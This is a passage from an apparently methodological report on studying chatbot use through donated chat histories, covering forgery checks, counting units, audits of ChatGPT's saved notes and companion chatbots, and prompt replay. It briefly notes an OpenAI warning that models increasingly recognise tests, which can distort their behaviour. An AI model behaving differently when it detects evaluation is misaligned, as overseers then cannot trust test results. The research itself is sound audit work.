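*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) reports such cheating. Some people sent in the same or nearly the same viewing history under different email addresses to collect more money. To find the copies, the researchers compared every pair of files by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two files share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. Two histories of 1,000 videos each, with 900 in common, would have a similarity of 900/1,100, or about 0.82. Unrelated histories would score close to zero.

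The same calculation would work on the message identifiers in ChatGPT exports, because two strangers' files should have almost none in common. A cheat could replace the identifiers, but comparing the text and times would still expose a lightly edited copy. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss study of people's willingness to donate chatbot conversations, tried to block anyone who had completed it in the previous seven days. At the start, it checked each participant's browser fingerprint, a set of technical details that makes a browser recognisable. This probably wouldn't stop someone who used a second device.

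Invented records are harder to catch in chat histories than in TikTok data. Zannettou and colleagues looked up the videos in each donated TikTok history and found details for at least 70% of the videos in every file, so they saw no sign of fabrication. A private conversation has no public copy to look up unless the user has shared it by link, which the researcher can open on the company's own site.

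Researchers can also check whether a file is internally consistent. Replies should come after the questions they answer, and no conversation should list a model that the company had not yet released. These checks catch careless forgeries. Karnam and colleagues made forgery more work by accepting only heavy users, but a language model could easily write a long, plausible history.

Linking a donated history to a second record can provide stronger evidence that the history is genuine, even when the researchers didn't intend it as a check. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues asked people for their Prolific records months after they had donated their ChatGPT histories. For 68.4% of the workers, the history included help with a study at a time when their Prolific record showed them working on it. A stranger's history would have been unlikely to match in this way. Workers could also have edited the Prolific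 record, but few would have had a reason to make the two agree.

### Ways to authenticate a file

In a live check, the donor signs in to the chatbot during a video call and opens conversations that the researcher picks at random from the donated file. A match proves that the account contains those conversations, but not that the donor typed them. If the researcher also picks conversations from the account's own list, the check can reveal ones that the donor left out. The check takes staff time and makes the donor show private conversations to another person. The Utrecht study came close to this arrangement, since an assistant was present to help and encourage students while they downloaded and donated their files. Verifying the data was not part of the assistant's role, but the students had little opportunity to forge a history.

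A company could instead sign each export. It would use a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone could check the code with the company's published key. Changing one character of the file would make the check fail. A valid signature would prove that the file had not changed since the company issued it, but not that the company had included everything. The auditor would also need the company it was auditing to cooperate.

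A signature on the whole file conflicts with tools such as Port, because it no longer matches the file once a donor removes a conversation. The company would have to sign each message or conversation separately so that the donor could withhold some and still prove the rest were genuine.

*Data-NoMAD* (2025) presents a related method for survey data. When a researcher downloads a dataset from a survey platform, the tool computes a short code, called a hash, from each column. The hash changes if the data change, so anyone can later recompute it to check whether the researcher altered anything. A donation site could hash each chat history on arrival. This would help researchers answer a company that accused them of tampering, but it would not detect changes a donor made before uploading.

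A donor can cryptographically prove that a chatbot company's website sent a particular piece of text, without the company's help and without revealing the rest of the page. When the donor opens the conversation in a browser, an independent server helps set up the encrypted connection but cannot read what passes through it. The proof covers only what the donor chooses to show, so it cannot establish that a history is complete.

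Neither Karnam and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report checking for forged files, by these methods or any other, so their findings rest partly on trust in their donors. That does not mean many of the files were false, and a few forgeries would make little difference for most purposes.

### When the record is good enough

A gap in the record can matter more when researchers are measuring something rare. Suppose donors had 1,000 conversations and deleted 50, including 25 about sexual health. If 19 of the remaining 950 were about sexual health, the researchers would report a share of 2% when the true share was 4.4%. If 380 of the remaining conversations were about work, the researchers would report 40%, and the true share would be between 38% and 43%, whatever the deleted conversations were about.

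A few forged files can also distort estimates of rare uses. If three of the 300 files that Karnam and colleagues collected were forged, the list of most common topics would hardly change. But if three genuine donors had asked how to make a weapon and the three forged files showed the same request, the apparent number of such users would double from three to six.

Premise 4 is therefore reasonable for common uses of a chatbot and for patterns in when people use it. It also holds for much of what the product visibly did, including its replies and the pages it cited, if the export recorded them and the researchers kept them. It fails for a person's total use of AI unless the donor supplies records from every service. It also fails for the reasons behind a chatbot's behaviour and for what the company did afterwards, because that evidence is in the developer logs.

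Auditors should take the most care to authenticate a conversation when it is the only one used to refute a company's claim, because one convincing forgery would appear to refute the claim too. Before publishing, they should at least watch the donor open the conversation on the company's own site.

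## What donated histories show about how people use chatbots

Chatbot use for a given purpose can be measured by the number of people who use it that way, or by the number of conversations, turns or hours they spend on it. These measures can give very different results because a few people use chatbots much more than everyone else. The 36 students Ammari and colleagues studied averaged 45 sessions each, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the students differed, was 66. Since nobody can have fewer than zero sessions, a spread that wide means a few students had far more than 45.

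### Four ways to count the same conversations

Suppose ten people use a chatbot for a month. Nine each have ten two-turn conversations, including one about health. The tenth has 110 ten-turn conversations, all role-play with an invented character.

| Unit | Health | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| People who did it at least once | 90% | 10% |
| Each person's own share of conversations, averaged | 9% | 10% |
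| All conversations | 4.5% | 55% |
| All turns | 1.4% | 86% |

All eight figures are correct. A health official who wants to know how many people ask a chatbot about their health needs the first row, while someone who wants to know what most of the chatbot's work consists of needs the last. Sehgal and colleagues' study of depression symptoms used the second row's method, which gives every donor equal weight.

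Counting every conversation can give a very different result from counting one per user. In the WildChat sample that *AI Fiction in the Wild* analysed, fiction made up 34% of all conversations, but only 7.1% when the researchers kept one conversation per user. The second figure is approximate because WildChat identifies users by IP address, which several people can share.

Heavy users also talk to chatbots about different things than light users do. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that programming made up 5.1% of conversations among the least active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 8.9% among the most active, while travel fell from 3.2% to 1.2%. In an experiment with ChatGPT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that small talk grew more than any other category as people used the chatbot more. Because the topics that grew with heavier use differed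 between the two studies, there is no general rule for converting a share of conversations into a share of people.

Chatbot use is hardest to measure by time. The conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected averaged 16.6 hours but only six turns, so most of that time must have passed while the donor was doing something else. In *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Voncken (2025) deals with this by counting a new session after 30 minutes without a message.

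### Three hundred long histories

For Karnam and colleagues' InVivoGPT dataset, 300 people in the United States and four European countries donated 138,000 ChatGPT conversations containing 825,000 turns between July 2025 and January 2026. To take part, people on Prolific needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Donors earned money for their files and another $2 for answering a survey. The average donor had 461 conversations and had been active for almost two years.

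The 300 heavy WildChat users sampled for comparison had almost as many conversations, 125,000, but less than half as many turns per conversation. Researchers who relied on WildChat would therefore see fewer of the long exchanges in which people explain their circumstances or return to a problem.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describe the topic of each donated conversation. Software grouped the descriptions into 99 clusters, which two researchers merged into 40 topics. Health was the most common topic (10.1%), followed by finance (9.4%), role-play (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). The health questions ranged from skin care and weight loss to medication doses and possible diagnoses. In Microsoft's report on Copilot, health was also the most common topic on phones.

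These shares are percentages of conversations, so a donor with 2,000 conversations has twenty times the weight of a donor with 100. In the survey, 45% of donors said they used ChatGPT for medical advice. That is consistent with health making up 10.1% of conversations, because many people can each ask about their health occasionally.

GPT-4o's labels contain many errors. To check them, two researchers labelled 50 conversations by hand, a third settled their disagreements, and the team compared the results with GPT-4o's labels.

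| Label | Share of GPT-4o's labels that matched |
|---|---|
| Topic | 70% |
| Role the user gave ChatGPT | 72% |
| Whether the user followed a suggestion | 75% |
| Personal data | 79% |
| Human-like language, user's side | 82% |
| Human-like language, ChatGPT's side | 83% |

The human labellers also disagreed with each other fairly often, which suggests that some of these categories are hard for anyone to apply. Fifty conversations across 40 topics average barely more than one per topic, too few to show how accurate the health label is. Mislabelling could easily reverse the order of health and finance, which are 0.7 percentage points apart. Karnam and colleagues present their results as signs of broad trends rather than precise measurements.

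### The growth of companion use

GPT-4o also labelled each turn by whether the donor was treating ChatGPT as an advisor, an assistant or a companion. Companion turns, which are social or emotional exchanges on a more equal footing, made up 14.2% of all turns. Their most common topics were role-play and mental health. Donors treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of turns when they spoke to it, compared with 13.7% when they used text or images.

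The growth in companion use looks large or small depending on how it is measured. The proportion of donors with at least one companion turn in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Over the same period, the average donor's share of companion turns rose from 5.7% to 9.1%. Companion turns made up 14.2% of all donors' turns combined, which is higher than both averages and suggests that donors who treat ChatGPT as a companion write more than the others.

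The first measure can rise simply because people chat more. Suppose one turn in every hundred is companion-like, for everyone and in every month. Someone with 50 turns in a month then has a 40% chance of at least one companion-like turn, and someone with 120 has a 70% chance. More chatting could therefore account for the whole rise from 40% to 70%. The rise from 5.7% to 9.1% is better evidence that companion use grew, because more chatting alone would not increase it.

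The classifier might still have produced some of that increase. GPT-4o labelled the role each donor gave the chatbot based on the whole conversation, including ChatGPT's replies. Over the period, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from 30% to around 60%, while the donors' rate stayed between 20% and 30%. Warmer replies could have led GPT-4o to label a conversation as companionship even when the donor was typing the same things as before. The measure of donors' human-like language is also crude, since it counts "please" and any "you" addressed to ChatGPT.

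### Following the chatbot's suggestions

Karnam and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT steered the conversation, which they defined as ending a reply with a question or an offer that the donor took up. This happened in 18.3% of turns. In another 24.6%, ChatGPT made a suggestion that the donor did not follow, and in the remaining 57.1% it made none. Donors followed about 43% of the suggestions they received.

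In the paper's most striking trend, the share of conversations in which donors followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before GPT-4o's release to almost 50% afterwards. Karnam and colleagues describe these figures as shares of conversations, but while discussing a chart of the average percentage of turns per donor, so the unit is somewhat uncertain. A rise from 11% to 50% of turns would be a much larger change.

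If the increase is counted by conversation, it could have happened without users becoming more compliant. For example, ChatGPT might have five chances to make a suggestion in each conversation, and users might always follow 43% of its suggestions. If it makes a suggestion at 5% of those chances, users will follow at least one in about 10% of conversations. If it makes one at 30% of those chances, users will follow at least one in 50% of conversations. To show that users had become more compliant, researchers would need to show that they followed a larger share of ChatGPT's suggestions than before.

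The definition also covers requests for information. If ChatGPT asks which country a donor pays tax in and the donor answers, the exchange counts as successful steering, though most people would consider the question sensible. The result is good evidence that ChatGPT began to prompt its users more and that they often responded, but weaker evidence that it took conversations in directions users had not intended.

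### Ageing accounts and changing membership

Most of the trends in InVivoGPT compare calendar months, but the donors differ from month to month because people joined ChatGPT at different times. If programmers joined first and people with health questions joined later, the share of health conversations would rise even if no individual's usage changed. People who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and gave up are missing because they couldn't meet the activity rule.

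In early 2023 every donor was new to ChatGPT, but by 2025 many had used it for two years, long enough to find new uses for it. A monthly chart therefore mixes donors' growing familiarity with changes in the product and in the public's habits.

| Trend in InVivoGPT | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| Programming down 52%, health up 33% and role-play up 186% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Changing membership |
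| A wider range of topics per donor | Ageing accounts, more conversations per month |
| Donors with a companion turn, from 40% to nearly 70% | Ageing accounts, changing membership, more turns per month |
| Donors revealing personal data, from 60–70% to over 90% | The same three |
| Conversations with a followed suggestion, from 11% to almost 50% | More suggestions from ChatGPT, longer conversations |
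| ChatGPT's human-like messages, from 30% to around 60% | Changing membership, if ChatGPT adapts to the user |

The last trend is the most reliable. It concerns ChatGPT's words rather than the donors', and the rate was similar across topics, so a change in what people talked about is unlikely to explain why the rate doubled.

### Comparing donors with their earlier selves

Researchers can remove the effect of changes in who is in the sample by comparing each donor only with that donor's own past. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs as Oracles* to study what they call oracle use, which is asking a chatbot to settle a personal question that has no single right answer. Asking "Should I take the job?" counts as oracle use, but asking what to consider before deciding does not.

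The 52 donors were Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had each had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot. Each donor uploaded a history to the researchers' website, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the messages. The donor then gave the researchers a file of labels and dates without the text. This protects donors, but nobody can later relabel the messages with a better classifier.

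The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, of which about 30,600 were personal questions. Membership changed enormously. The first three months contained 82 messages from three donors, and the last three contained 23,714 messages from all 52. Cheng and colleagues therefore fitted a model with a separate baseline for each donor:

log(p / (1 − p)) = αᵢ + βt

Here p is the probability that a personal question from donor i is an oracle request, αᵢ is that donor's baseline, and t is the time in years. Because each donor has their own baseline, β reflects only changes within individuals. The odds of an oracle request rose by 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 63%. If half of a donor's personal questions were oracle requests, that increase would bring the share to 58% a year later.

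This result depends on the denominator. As a share of all messages, oracle requests did not change significantly, partly because donors less often asked the chatbot to write personal messages for them. The number of oracle requests per donor more than doubled each year, but the total number of messages doubled too. A journalist could accurately report either the growth in requests or their flat share.

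When researchers compare donors with their earlier selves, they cannot tell whether people grew more dependent with practice or whether newer chatbots encouraged dependent requests, because accounts age at the same time as chatbots change. Researchers could compare people who joined at different times, but early and late joiners may differ in other ways.

### What people say and what they do

A survey is much cheaper than a donation study, so it matters whether people can describe their own use accurately. Before showing donors any analysis, Cheng and colleagues asked them to pick from a list of eight the roles they had given AI in the past six months, and to rank those roles by frequency. The list consisted of four pairs, each with an oracle version of a role and one that left the judgement to the user.

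| Task | Oracle role | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: says what something means | Contextualizer: offers several explanations |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: gives a verdict | Deliberator: sets out the considerations |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: picks for the user | Strategist: lays out options |
| Writing to other people | Ghost-writer: decides what to say | Editor: improves the user's draft |

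Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. Donors who were wrong mostly understated their oracle use. Decision-maker was the most common role in the donors' records, but they ranked it third. They ranked deliberator second, although it was second to last. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at the six months the question covered.

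Cheng and colleagues warn that donors may have understood the roles differently from how the classifier applied them, and the survey's wording makes this plausible. The survey described the deliberator role as helping the user get more information to make a judgement, so someone who had looked up facts before making a decision could reasonably have chosen it. The classifier, however, assigned this role only to messages that asked for considerations or perspectives on a personal matter, and put factual questions outside all eight roles.

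The classifier was also unreliable at separating the roles. Two people checked its labels on 219 messages and agreed with 72% and 74% of them. Of 30 messages labelled as interpreter requests, one checker accepted 9 and the other 14. Some donors whom the study counts as wrong about their main role may therefore have been right. The oracle labels were more reliable, and each checker accepted 78% of them. The finding that people understate their oracle use is therefore better supported than the count of 12 in 52.

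Afterwards, 92% of donors agreed that the report on their use was accurate. This somewhat supports the labels, and the website showed donors examples from their own conversations. But the average history contained about 2,700 messages, far more than anyone would check against a chart.

Voncken recruited 93 people through a company intranet and Instagram, and 24 of them uploaded their ChatGPT histories. To protect their privacy, he compared the 24 histories with the answers of 24 survey respondents as two separate groups, without linking histories to survey answers.

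The survey and the donated logs showed similar amounts of ChatGPT use but different kinds of use. Sessions per day and minutes per session were about the same, though the survey group reported roughly 2.5 more sessions a week. The share of people who typically wrote a short paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey, while the share who typically wrote a single short sentence was 42 points higher in the logs. The median respondent named two kinds of task, but the median history contained four. Coding and translation were much more common in the histories than in the survey.

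Voncken suggests that people remember their long, carefully written prompts and forget quick ones. That is plausible, but the two groups may have contained different people. The close match on the amount of use also does not necessarily mean that individuals reported their own use accurately. If half the respondents overstated their sessions and the other half understated them equally, the group's typical answer would still be right.

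Labelling errors could also have added to the number of tasks in the logs. In a test of 100 prompts, Voncken's classifier labelled 13 as brainstorming or fun, but only three were. He counted a task as part of someone's regular use if it made up at least 10% of their prompts and appeared at least five times. At the test's error rate, a person who hardly ever brainstormed could pass the 10% threshold on false labels alone.

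Voncken's results suggest that surveys may be adequate for estimating how often a group uses a chatbot. Surveys appear less reliable for measuring what people ask of it, especially when the categories are as close as seeking advice and seeking a decision. Linking each person's answers to their own chat history, as Cheng and colleagues did, is the better test of memory, provided the survey and the classifier define the categories the same way.

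### What whole histories add

With donated chat histories, researchers can question the donors and count health questions by person as well as by conversation. They can also follow one donor through several versions of ChatGPT and, if they have kept the text, relabel it when they doubt the first classifier. Surveys also reach known people but depend on their memory. Company usage reports draw on far more conversations than any donation study, but outsiders can't question the users or recount the results in another unit, such as people instead of conversations.

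Researchers can also ask donors about things that their chat histories don't contain. After looking at their results, 23 of the 52 donors in Cheng and colleagues' study said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. Developer logs could show how often those people asked a chatbot to decide for them, but not whether they wished they had asked less.

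## Using donated conversations to check how the product behaves

A donated chat history contains the chatbot's messages as well as the donor's. Researchers can therefore use it to check claims about the chatbot's conduct, such as how often it steers a conversation or refers a distressed user to a professional, in addition to claims about use, such as how many people ask it about their health.

An audit of how a product behaves can often use a less representative group of donors than an audit of how people use it. A single genuine record can prove that a behaviour occurs, though not how often. To estimate how often a chatbot searches the web when someone asks about train times, researchers need a good sample of such questions, but questions from programmers would work nearly as well as anyone else's. This no longer holds when the product treats people differently, for example because it remembers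 things about them or gives subscribers a better model.

### What ChatGPT saves about its users

OpenAI's documentation says ChatGPT may add useful details to its saved notes about a user without the user asking. It also says OpenAI has trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* compared this policy with the notes in the histories of 80 donors from InVivoGPT. ChatGPT saves a note by calling an internal tool, and the export records each call along with the message that prompted it. GPT-4o labelled the 2,050 notes, which came from 65 of the donors, using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of the notes and "special category" data (especially sensitive information, such as health or religion) in 7%. About 35% of participants had health information in their notes.

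The 28% is weak evidence against OpenAI because the GDPR counts a person's name as personal data, and the policy doesn't rule out saving names. The 7% that were sensitive, about 144 notes, are more relevant. Even if all 84 notes that donors asked for were sensitive, about 60 other sensitive notes were saved without a request.

Both counts are uncertain. The researchers found requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "add to memory". The terms they list are English, but 30 of the 65 donors mainly used other languages, so the search probably missed some requests. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels 74% of the time. The study still gives good reason to think the training often fails. It doesn't show that OpenAI misdescribed the training, since a company can train a product not to do something without fully succeeding. A stricter audit would need OpenAI to state how often it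 expects ChatGPT to break the rule.

The paper also reports that 84% of the notes are grounded in what users wrote, but that figure is the average share of a note's words that appear somewhere in the user's history. In a long history, many words will match by chance. The share falls to 47% when a note is compared only with the message that prompted it. GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence of accuracy. It rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or closely paraphrased by users, and another 14% as following logically from what users had written. One of the weaker notes recorded that a user liked Nirvana after the user had asked for similar bands.

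### How companion chatbots respond to distress

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Replika and Character.AI, which both offer chatbots for companionship, respond to vulnerable users. It reused 553 transcripts that people had donated for *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025). It excluded role-play in which the user was telling a story or playing a fictional character, and conversations that contained little beyond greetings. This left 145 transcripts, 47 of the 57 from Replika and 98 of the 496 from Character.AI.

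The filter makes sense, because a character's reply to fictional grief is weak evidence of how it would reply to real grief. But the filter removed four-fifths of the Character.AI transcripts, so the results cover only a small part of how those donors used the product. It may also have removed some conversations in which people expressed real distress through a character.

For comparison, the researchers used 386 conversations from a controlled study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a research chatbot built on GPT-4.1. A classifier sorted each user message into one of five states, such as seeking help or feeling distress with no outside cause, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. Chu and colleagues then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to a user in a given state. They used inverse reinforcement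 learning, which infers the preferences that best explain a series of choices. Overall, this method predicted new conversations about as well as simple percentages did, so readers can treat the results roughly as percentages of replies.

When users described distress with no outside cause, GPT-4.1 gave advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Replika asked follow-up questions 22 points more often than Character.AI. When users asked for help, there were no reliable differences between the three.

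These differences may come from how the conversations were collected rather than from the products. The GPT-4.1 conversations took place in a scheduled experiment, while Replika and Character.AI users chose what to discuss and which transcripts to donate. Chu and colleagues therefore describe their results as differences between datasets and settings. The classifier found only about a third of the replies that human checkers labelled as pushback, boundary-setting or referral, so the study understates how often the chatbots did these things.

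The donated Character.AI transcripts involved 112 characters, and the researchers couldn't see the settings that gave each one its personality. If a character answered a grieving user coldly, the cause might be Character.AI's model, or the character's creator might have asked for a cold detective. Donors could help by naming the character, so that researchers could at least read any description its creator had made public.

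By contrast, Chu and colleagues knew the research chatbot's settings and could follow the same people. The chatbot's rate of follow-up questions to users with this kind of distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week, while the mix of user states stayed steady.

### When users explain the difference

Two chatbots that behave identically can look different because their users send different prompts, a problem statisticians call confounding. Suppose both chatbots search the web for 60% of travel prompts and 5% of programming prompts. If half of one chatbot's prompts are about travel and the rest are about programming, it will search for 32.5% of them. If a tenth of the other chatbot's prompts are about travel and the rest are about programming, it will search for 10.5%. A researcher who compared only these totals would wrongly conclude that the first chatbot was about three times as likely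 to search when given the same prompt.

Amani and colleagues measured rates of web search in donated histories and in an experiment that gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. The table's rates for donated histories are calculated from the paper's counts of turns.

| Company | Donated turns with a search | Model in the experiment | Searches for 1,000 identical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
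| OpenAI | 6.1% | GPT-5.3-chat | 140 |
| Anthropic | 2.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 |
| xAI | 5.6% | Grok-4.3 | 766 |
| DeepSeek | 4.8% | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 |

Claude searched least often in the donated histories but most often in the experiment, while OpenAI showed the reverse pattern. Different prompts could explain part of this. Claude's search results often came from programming sites, which suggests that its donors asked many programming questions, and these rarely led to searches on any of the services. The donated histories also include older models and cover a period when searching became much more common, whereas the experiment used only recent models.

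One remedy is to compare only prompts on the same topic, in the same language and from the same month. In the invented example, matching by topic would show that the two chatbots behave identically. With real donations, matching soon leaves too little data. The 102 Claude donors had only 1,696 turns with a search, and splitting these by topic and month would leave very few in each group. Prompts on the same topic can also differ in ways that matter. For example, a question about tomorrow's trains to Rome needs a search more than a question about the city's history does.

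### Replaying donated prompts

In a replay, researchers send the same donated prompts to several models, so differences between users can't affect the comparison. Amani and colleagues took 1,000 opening messages from donated ChatGPT conversations. Software excluded conversations with identifying details, and the researchers checked the remaining prompts by hand before sending them to the models.

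Replay can also show what would have happened if the chatbot had acted differently. For the prompts that led a model to search, the researchers blocked the search and asked again. Another model graded the accuracy of both answers from 1 to 5. Searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50 but slightly lowered Claude's, from 3.41 to 3.29. These grades are not very reliable, however. Three people who graded 30 answers for accuracy usually came within a point of each other, but by a stricter measure they agreed barely more than chance would predict. The answers therefore need better grading before anyone relies on the small drop for Claude.

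The choice of prompts also limits what a replay can show. All 1,000 came from ChatGPT users, and the researchers chose 500 of them because they had originally led to a search. Claude searched on 825 of the 1,000 prompts, but that doesn't mean it searches 83% of the time for its own users. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to replay a random sample of prompts from Claude users.

AI companies use replay too. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that this covers a wider range of situations than the usual tests. OpenAI found that rates of bad behaviour measured on prompts from WildChat, which outsiders can also use, were "surprisingly predictive" of the rates in its own products. The result is encouraging for independent auditors, although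 only OpenAI has the data to confirm it.

### What replay loses

Amani and colleagues replayed only opening messages, which avoids the problem that users' later messages may not fit a new model's replies. For example, a user might have answered "since March" when the original chatbot asked how long they had felt unwell. If the new model gives advice instead of asking, that answer no longer makes sense. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which changed a chatbot's earlier replies but kept the users' recorded messages, acknowledges that its method can't capture how users would have adapted to the changed replies.

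Replays usually go through a company's API rather than its app, so they leave out parts of what users experience. A ChatGPT user whose saved notes mention diabetes may get different meal suggestions from someone without such a note. Researchers could add the notes back if the export contains them, but they can't add instructions they have never seen. In the donated histories, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several search queries at once, but through the APIs only OpenAI's model did. In another example, from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), outsiders have no way to run large-scale automated tests of OpenAI's system for moving sensitive conversations to a reasoning model.

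Researchers also can't replay conversations on a model that its developer has withdrawn. Donated conversations may then be the only evidence outsiders have of how it behaved. Even a model that remains available may change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between tests in mid-August and early October, although the researchers had used the same interface.

### The same person before and after a model change

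Comparing donors with their earlier selves, as the study of oracle use did, can also show the effect of a new model. Unlike replay, this keeps the app's memory and hidden instructions in place. The comparison works best when users didn't choose the change, because people who switch models may do so just as they start a different kind of work.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used such a case. An American export control order made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable to every customer from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The researchers tracked how often software projects accepted code changes from developers who had been using the model, and compared them with developers who had never used it. This design is called difference-in-differences:

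effect = (change among affected users) − (change among unaffected users)

For example, donated histories might show that a chatbot asks follow-up questions in 20% of its replies. If a new model then arrives and the figure rises to 35% for donors who received it and 25% for those who didn't, the estimated effect of the new model is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without it.

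People may write differently to a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording had settled into a pattern with the old model and changed when they switched. A difference between the old and new models' replies could therefore come partly from the prompts. If both models are still available, researchers can check by running the earlier prompts on both.

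The date of the change may also be unknown. According to *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), OpenAI often changed GPT-5's instructions and settings without notice, so differences between weeks might not come from a single version. Sending identical prompts at regular intervals can reveal such changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this with several chatbots. When the researchers' account was moved to a new Mistral interface in September 2026, Mistral's average score for presidential actions dropped at once from 3.20 to 2.50, and its comments nearly tripled in length.

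### Volunteers who run the same test together

Donors rarely send the same prompt to the same product at the same time, but volunteers can arrange to do so. The advocacy group Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union used coordinated volunteers to test whether the grocery delivery service Instacart, which sold AI pricing software to retailers, showed different shoppers different prices.

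Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests run in September 2025. In each one, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products from one shop into their online baskets at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices and left without buying anything. Of the 437 people who sent in data, 193 provided usable records.

Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the products. Among those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. One basket from a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper. Everyone chose the same products from the same shop at the same time, so differences in product, shop or time could not explain the different prices. Donated receipts from ordinary shopping would not have ruled out these explanations.

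The test couldn't show how Instacart decided who saw which price. Age, race, gender and income didn't explain the price differences, though the sample was small and unrepresentative. Instacart replied that it had assigned customers to prices at random in short tests, without using personal data, and the results are consistent with that.

Instacart also disputed the estimate that the price differences could cost a household about $1,200 a year, and this objection is strong. The researchers multiplied a typical 7% difference between basket totals by a family's annual grocery bill of $17,424. The totals they list suggest that 7% is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. A family would therefore lose $1,200 only if it always saw the highest prices when it would otherwise have seen the lowest, which is very unlikely if prices are assigned at random.

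The main finding held up, and Instacart ended all its item price tests that December. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that retailers and food brands could still test promotions and discounts. In 2026 Instacart promised that customers shopping from the same store at the same time would always see the same item prices. Volunteers could check that promise by repeating the test, and one genuine pair of conflicting screenshots would show that Instacart had broken it.

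Volunteers could test a chatbot in the same way, by asking the same question at the same time from their own accounts. This would keep the memory and hidden instructions that an API replay loses, and could reveal that a company was trying different versions on different users. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question by chance, so each volunteer would need to ask several times in separate chats. If answers differed more between accounts than within them, the researchers could check whether memory, subscriptions or company experiments might explain the difference.

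A coordinated test covers only the questions that researchers think to ask. Invented questions may also look artificial, and OpenAI warns that models have become better at recognising tests, which can distort their behaviour. Donated conversations can help with both problems by supplying questions that people have asked, provided the donors agree and researchers first remove anything that could identify the donors.

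## Who donates and whom they can represent

Most people who could donate their chatbot history don't. Self-selection is the difference between those who do and the users researchers want them to represent. Premise 5 of the case for donation is that this difference is small or that researchers can correct for it.

### Four losses between users and donors

The first loss is in coverage, because recruiters never reach most users. A study advertised on Prolific misses everyone who doesn't do paid research online. Eligibility rules then remove more people, often those who use the product least. Some of the remaining people refuse, and others agree but never upload a file. Within this last group, Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, separate people who give up while waiting for the company to send their data from those who change their minds when they see what the file contains.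 But researchers often can't tell these cases apart, or distinguish them from refusals.

Sehgal and colleagues published the figures for each stage of recruitment in their study of AI help on Prolific.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the eligibility questions | 4,600 | |
| Met the eligibility rules | 2,884 | 63% |
| Donated a ChatGPT history | 767 | 27% |
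| Returned months later with a Prolific record | 425 | 55% |
| Had usable submissions | 408 | 96% |

The final sample was 14% of the eligible people. For a study that needed only the chat histories, the largest loss is the 2,117 eligible people who never donated. They presumably include people who refused, abandoned the survey or couldn't produce the file.

The first row already excludes most ChatGPT users, because only experienced Prolific members in three countries could see the study. Sehgal and colleagues' study of depression symptoms recruited 766 people under the same rules. The participants' average age was 36, 71% were white and 87% had free ChatGPT accounts. The researchers call this a convenience sample and say their rules probably favoured people used to online research and digital tools.

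The researchers also checked whether the 425 donors who returned differed from the 342 who didn't. The two groups had used ChatGPT about equally often, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day, and were similar in age, gender, ethnicity and country. This suggests that losing donors at the second request for data did little to skew the sample. But everyone in the comparison had already donated once, so it doesn't show whether the 767 donors resembled the 2,117 people who never donated. All 2,884 had said how long and how often they used ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare those answers.

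Another result suggests donors may have been unusual. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study, whereas the donated records showed such help for 68% of workers. The survey included people who rarely used ChatGPT, but if the roughly 63% who used it at least weekly had behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole sample would have used AI on a study. A version of the question that concealed individual answers raised the estimate only to 14%.

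Donors may have used AI more than other workers. Survey respondents may also have forgotten using it once or twice, and with an average of about 1,700 submissions per donor, the classifier had many chances to make a mistake. Asking donors the survey question would help separate these explanations.

### Willing people who never deliver a file

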